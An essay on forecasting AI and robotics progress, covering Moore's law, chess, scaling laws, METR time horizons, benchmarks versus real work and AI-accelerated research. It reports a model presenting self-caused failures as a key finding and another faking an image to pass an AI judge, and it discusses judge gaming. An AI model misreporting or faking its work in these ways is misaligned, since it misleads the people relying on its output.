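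Early success can be evidence that a method will reach its goal, but it isn't proof. Suppose that one new method in ten eventually succeeds, and that promising early results come from 90 per cent of the methods that succeed and 60 per cent of those that stall. Out of 100 methods, 9 will start well and succeed, and 54 will start well and stall. A promising start therefore raises the chance of success only from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. The increase is small because methods that stall also often start well. Almost any selection improves on random designs, so a robot that crawls after a hundred generations was to be expected whether or not the method could go much further.

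Dreyfus also made the bolder claim that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. The fallacy is to treat an early success as proof that a path leads to the goal. Dreyfus's claim doesn't follow from it, because possible obstacles don't prove that the path fails.

Brooks makes a similar comparison in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, likening deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, but no improvement to an aeroplane will take it to the Moon, which stands for human-level intelligence. That requires a rocket, which works on different principles. Unlike Dreyfus's hill, this analogy allows for an approach to have enormous practical success and still reach a dead end. Brooks admits that he held the belief first and looked for the analogy afterwards, so it illustrates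 his view but is not evidence for it. It remains in dispute whether improving deep learning could lead to human-level intelligence.

Brooks's dated forecasts are more useful as evidence. In January 2018 he published a long list of them, which he has scored every year since. He predicted that no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counted this as correct in 2026, about 18 months early, because he had seen no robot that could do even one of the tasks reliably. He also admits that some of his forecasts were too optimistic, such as weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

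However, Brooks grades his own forecasts, and a forecast that a technology will arrive "no earlier than" a given date can fail only if it arrives sooner. He has also had to decide which taxis count as driverless. When Waymo's taxis arrived, remote staff could still give them instructions, which was not what he had meant by driverless in 2018. He chose to count such taxis for one forecast, that 50 large American cities would not have them before 2028, and he still expects that forecast to hold.

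### Extrapolations that held

Some forecasters extended a curve a long way and were right. The most famous is Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled roughly every year and was then about 50. He predicted that the doubling would continue for at least ten years and bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

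According to the Computer History Museum, Moore drew his line through just five data points. That resembles the mistake in the curve comparison above, but Moore also looked for a ceiling. Existing methods could fit 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch across. He thought that making nearly every chip work would take engineering effort but faced no fundamental obstacle. He also expected that heat would not be a barrier, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component.

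In 1975 Moore reported that the industry had met his ten-year projection, and he lowered his forecast for future growth to a doubling every two years. If the original rate had held for thirty years, a chip in 1995 would have had about 68 billion components, but Intel's Pentium processor of that year had nearly 5 million transistors.

Moore's law also held partly because chip companies planned their products around it, and suppliers of lenses, materials and machinery had to keep up. Craig Barrett, a former head of Intel, called it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". No industry planned around a similar doubling in the abilities of evolved robots.

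In AI, the chess player and writer David Levy made a forecast in 1986 by plotting the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extending the line, which reached the world champion's level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, gives this forecast from a book Levy wrote with Monty Newborn. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, three years later than the line implied, but winning a six-game match does not prove that the machine was the stronger player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that the best program's rating passed the best human's only in 2006, twelve years later than forecast.

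Expert opinion was about as accurate. In 1989 Levy asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and the median answer was around 2000. His own answer was 2014, so he evidently no longer trusted his graph. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 but by 1993 had moved his guess to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years on positions with an isolated passed pawn, which can win or lose a game, and his program could not search far enough ahead to tell which. He was right about this weakness, but faster search was still enough to beat Kasparov.

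The chess forecast worked because its trend line measured what Levy wanted to predict. Ratings come from games against opponents, so a program cannot raise its rating by doing well at something easier. Computer speed also grew steadily, which kept pushing ratings up. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives an older estimate that each doubling of speed added about 50 rating points, and a newer one of about 30. At 50 points per doubling and one doubling every two years, programs would gain 450 points in 18 years. The lower estimate shows that returns to speed were diminishing, but slowly enough that programs still surpassed every human player.

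Moore's law and chess are also selected successes, since people remember the extrapolations that worked. A fairer test starts with a list of technologies and counts the failures too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for the costs of 53 technologies. It repeatedly picks a past date, forecasts later costs from earlier ones, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs.

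In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks never cancel out reliably, so they accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from a limited record, and an error in the trend grows with every year of the forecast. If the record covers *m* yearly changes and the shocks have standard deviation *s*, the error τ years ahead has a standard deviation of

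*s* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

With five years of data and shocks of about 10 per cent, a cost forecast is typically off by 11 per cent after one year, by a factor of 1.7 after ten years, and by a factor of 2.7 after twenty. With twenty years of data, the error after twenty years falls to a factor of about 1.9.

Farmer and Lafond extended this model to allow for shocks that last from one year to the next, and found that it described the real errors well. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. They also show that trends differ widely between technologies, and that new technologies do not always improve. The price of solar modules, adjusted for inflation, fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity, which appeared at about the same time, became two or three times as expensive, and coal showed no long-term trend in 150 years.

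*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on a cause of progress, how much of a product manufacturers had made. The forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so knowing how much had been made removed little of the uncertainty about progress.

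The successful forecasts predicted quantities with a long or well-understood record, and they concerned products or programs that already worked and that many people were improving. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and argues that people make badly wrong predictions by jumping from one time scale to another. Moore was forecasting the next decade of an established manufacturing process, while Sims and the Sussex researchers were forecasting the future of a research idea only a few years old, with a handful of demonstrations and no common score.

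Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin's 1990 forecast of artificial life depended on ideas that nobody yet had. In their 2015 study, Farmer and Lafond forecast only each technology's unit cost, because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies.

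## Whether current AI progress repeats the pattern

Unlike the early evolutionary roboticists, developers of large language models have a common score that they can measure over an enormous range of computing power. Some researchers therefore think today's forecasts are much better founded than those of Sims, Koza or de Garis. Others think forecasters are again confusing a test score with the ability it is supposed to measure. But several results from 2026 also contradicted pessimists, who had taken low early scores as a sign that progress would be slow.

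### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, its training data or the computing used to train it. For a language model, the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment (token) in text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every position in the text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*⁻², or about 14 per cent.

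In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss followed a power law over many orders of magnitude. If *C* is the amount of computing and *C*₀ is a constant,

loss = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Ten times the computing lowers a language model's loss by about 11 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

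Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the effect of model size (*N* parameters) from the effect of data (*D* tokens):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The formula's first term is the loss that would remain with any amount of computing, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate, so that ten times the computing means about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used a similar amount of computing for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did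 beat Gopher on most tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error to how it lowered the learning rate during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues instead traced most of the disagreement to how the study counted computation and tuned its small models. The same year, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the 2022 formula and got different constants but much the same advice. The 2020 curve had misled developers for two years even though it was smooth over many orders of magnitude. One large experiment was enough to expose the mistake, but evolutionary roboticists had no equivalent test.

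The best evidence for scaling laws comes from predictions made in advance. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss using a scaling law fitted to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. In 2024, Meta extrapolated over a similar range to predict its largest Llama 3 model's score on a test of school science, and the prediction was only slightly too low.

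### Time horizons

A lower loss does not tell anyone which jobs a model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, therefore measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that "length" means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. People first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task several times. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

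*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model can complete tasks of only about 70 minutes with 80 per cent reliability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then increased. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at around 135 days. METR published a new version in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to figures from The Information, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),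 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

Any single measurement is much less certain than the trend. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. The task set had only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours long, and METR had to guess how long a person would take on some of the hardest. By May 2026 METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that set.

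*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The analysis could not rule out a bias that grows with task length, which would arise if better programmers had attempted the harder tasks.

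The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the time humans took on each task with its difficulty for 26 models. Among tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated the progress of models whose horizons crossed the easier range, but it does not explain the rapid growth since, because recent horizons are many hours long.

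METR fits an exponential instead of a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, which does not rule out a ceiling.

### When a better score does not mean better work

Critics can accept that loss is predictable and still doubt that it predicts anything useful. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results from small language models on 46 tasks. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On others it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Many small models do no better than chance on hard questions, so some of the missing trends might appear in larger models.

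A model can improve without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 15 per cent, while a larger model gives them 30 and 35 per cent. The larger model has a lower loss because it gives the right answer a higher probability, but it chooses the wrong one. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified this effect in 2024 as one reason test scores are hard to forecast.

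In a more encouraging result from December 2025, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of data to parameters fixed. They found that a simple formula could predict scores on several popular tests from the amount of computing used in training. It extrapolated better than a method that first predicted the loss and then used it to predict the score. This suggests that scores can be predictable when developers change only the scale, but commercial models also differ in their data and training methods.

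Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned from text. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time studying how it scales. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, *R*, with a curve that levels off:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the computing needed to get halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets the steepness. For example, suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent, *B* is 1, and it gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours. It scores 40 per cent at that point, 50 per cent after 3,000 hours and 56 per cent after 9,000, but only 59.6 per cent after 99,000.

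Khatri and colleagues found that different training recipes had different ceilings, and that a recipe which led early could finish behind. A short run can therefore make the wrong method look best, which is the error critics warn about. But the team also used the curve to predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, so progress can be predictable even as it levels off. One recipe's ceiling is also not a limit on AI in general. Single runs of evolution flattened too, but the field stalled only because new methods did not improve the results much further.

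The clearest evidence that scores can overstate usefulness comes from Epoch AI, which tested six models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65 per cent of the required points in October 2026, yet every piece of their work would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

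Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it in one try. If an organisation drops tasks once AI can do them, a test on the remaining tasks will always show AI falling short.

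Results from METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data, which works out at about 12 minutes. For the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

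These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Employees give an AI vague requests, some of which may be impossible. If a quarter were impossible, even a perfect worker could succeed at most 75 per cent of the time, so its 80 per cent horizon would be zero. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which a constant share of impossible requests cannot easily explain.

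### When low early scores misled pessimists

Pessimists can extrapolate just as badly as optimists. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

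The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and measures how often human judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the first three scores below, and Anthropic reported the fourth.

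| When | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A straight line through the first two scores would reach only 8 or 9 per cent by November 2026, and an exponential curve would reach about 15 per cent. Part of the rise came from better test conditions rather than better models. By mid-2026 the agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their work. These aids still count as progress because customers can use them too.

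A simple calculation shows why such scores can rise suddenly. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 83 per cent of the time can do most of the steps but completes only about 2.5 per cent of projects. At 95.7 per cent per step, it completes about 41 per cent. On these assumptions, the later sixteenfold rise required only that the error rate per step fall from 17 per cent to about 4 per cent.

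Scores on new benchmarks also tend to start low because designers look for tasks that current models cannot do. Low first scores are therefore partly a result of selection, like the impressive creatures that Sims chose from many runs.

Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about a working week. Game-playing has improved as fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

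Some forecasts instead overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Robots that learn from data

Robots that learn from large collections of examples are the closest modern comparison with evolved robots. In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects used for training. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With data that four people collected in an afternoon, the robots succeeded at two tasks about 90 per cent of the time in unfamiliar surroundings.

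This gives robotics measured curves for task success on physical machines, which evolutionary roboticists never had. But each curve covers a single, fairly simple task. In November 2025 the company Generalist reported a broader scaling law based on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Its curve predicts the error in a robot's next movement, and as with loss in language models, it is unclear whether a smaller error means that the robot can do more jobs.

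The cost of data is a harder problem. A language model learns from text that people had already written for other reasons, while a robot company usually has to pay people to guide a robot or record their own hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist's 270,000 hours of data amount to 31 years. At the 10,000 hours a week it was adding, the company would need nearly 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data, or about 11 years if it doubled the rate every year. If labour cost $30 an hour, collecting that much data would cost about $26 billion.

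An hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of robot movement, so these figures indicate only the size of the problem. Robots may also need much less data if they start with a model already trained on text and video, or if they learn from their own attempts. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used a two-armed robot's own attempts to improve it, and the robot then made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

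Developers of humanoid robots are betting that video of people can replace much of the missing data. The American company Figure began collecting such video in homes in 2025. In an essay that September, Rodney Brooks argued that this approach cannot teach robots to use their hands with human skill. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people constantly adjust their grip by feel, but video does not record force or touch. He added that successful speech and vision systems had depended on carefully chosen ways of capturing the data, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch. He also considers large walking robots dangerous because they can fall on people, and a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass.

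The espresso robot counts against a broad version of this argument, because it did useful work with simple two-fingered grippers. It was not a humanoid and does not refute Brooks's claim about human-like dexterity. Robots that learn by trial and error in simulation can practise with contact forces, which video lacks, although simulators still model contact imperfectly. Brooks made a testable forecast in January 2026, predicting that humanoids in actual use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

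Early deployments do not settle the dispute. Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in 2025, but this was one repeated task. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics said it had already committed all of that year's Atlas humanoids to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai planned to start them on sorting parts in its Georgia car factory in 2028. Also in January 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work in its factories. The hours of useful work humanoids do without help would be a better measure of progress than orders and production plans, which reflect companies' confidence in them.

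### What the disagreement turns on

AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers automatically. AlphaEvolve and much of reinforcement learning depend on such checks. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate feedback on freelance work by building an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about older models' work, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed only 6.3 and 8.3 per cent.

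In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model, which requires skill with professional software that the agents lack. Training a model to satisfy a judge without that skill would reward more fakes, much as evolution rewarded creatures that exploited errors in a simulator. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could be useful for tracking progress. If judges improve along with the models they assess, slow feedback may become much less of an obstacle.

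A time horizon is a reasonable forecast target for someone who wants to know when AI will be able to complete well-specified programming tasks, but it does not carry over to all work. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer, so the index has no meaningful time horizon. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they could finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

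Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. If so, nobody can establish that capability in general is growing exponentially. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting something people care about directly, such as the share of paid projects that customers would accept.

METR's time-horizon trend offers a rough test of whether forecasts of AI progress match new data. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to about 7 hours by October 2026. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 and doubling every 135 days gives about 20 hours. The reported value was about 40 hours, so growth continued, but the first extrapolation was too low by a factor of more than five and the second by a factor of about two. These factors are unreliable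 because METR changed its tasks in between and measurements of horizons this long have large errors. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's loss passed a stricter test because they predicted a single, precisely defined number.

Lipson and Pollack had hoped for self-sustaining progress, but evolved robots never helped anyone design better ones. AI models already write software and run experiments for the companies that develop them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

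METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers randomly gave participants one of two models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. The speed of a program is easy to measure, so the gain may be smaller in research that depends on judgement. METR (2026) evaluated a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

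Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If each step of progress doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months, the next steps take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and in theory any number of them fits into two years. But if each step also requires twice as much research as the one before, every step takes 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how close the company is to either case.
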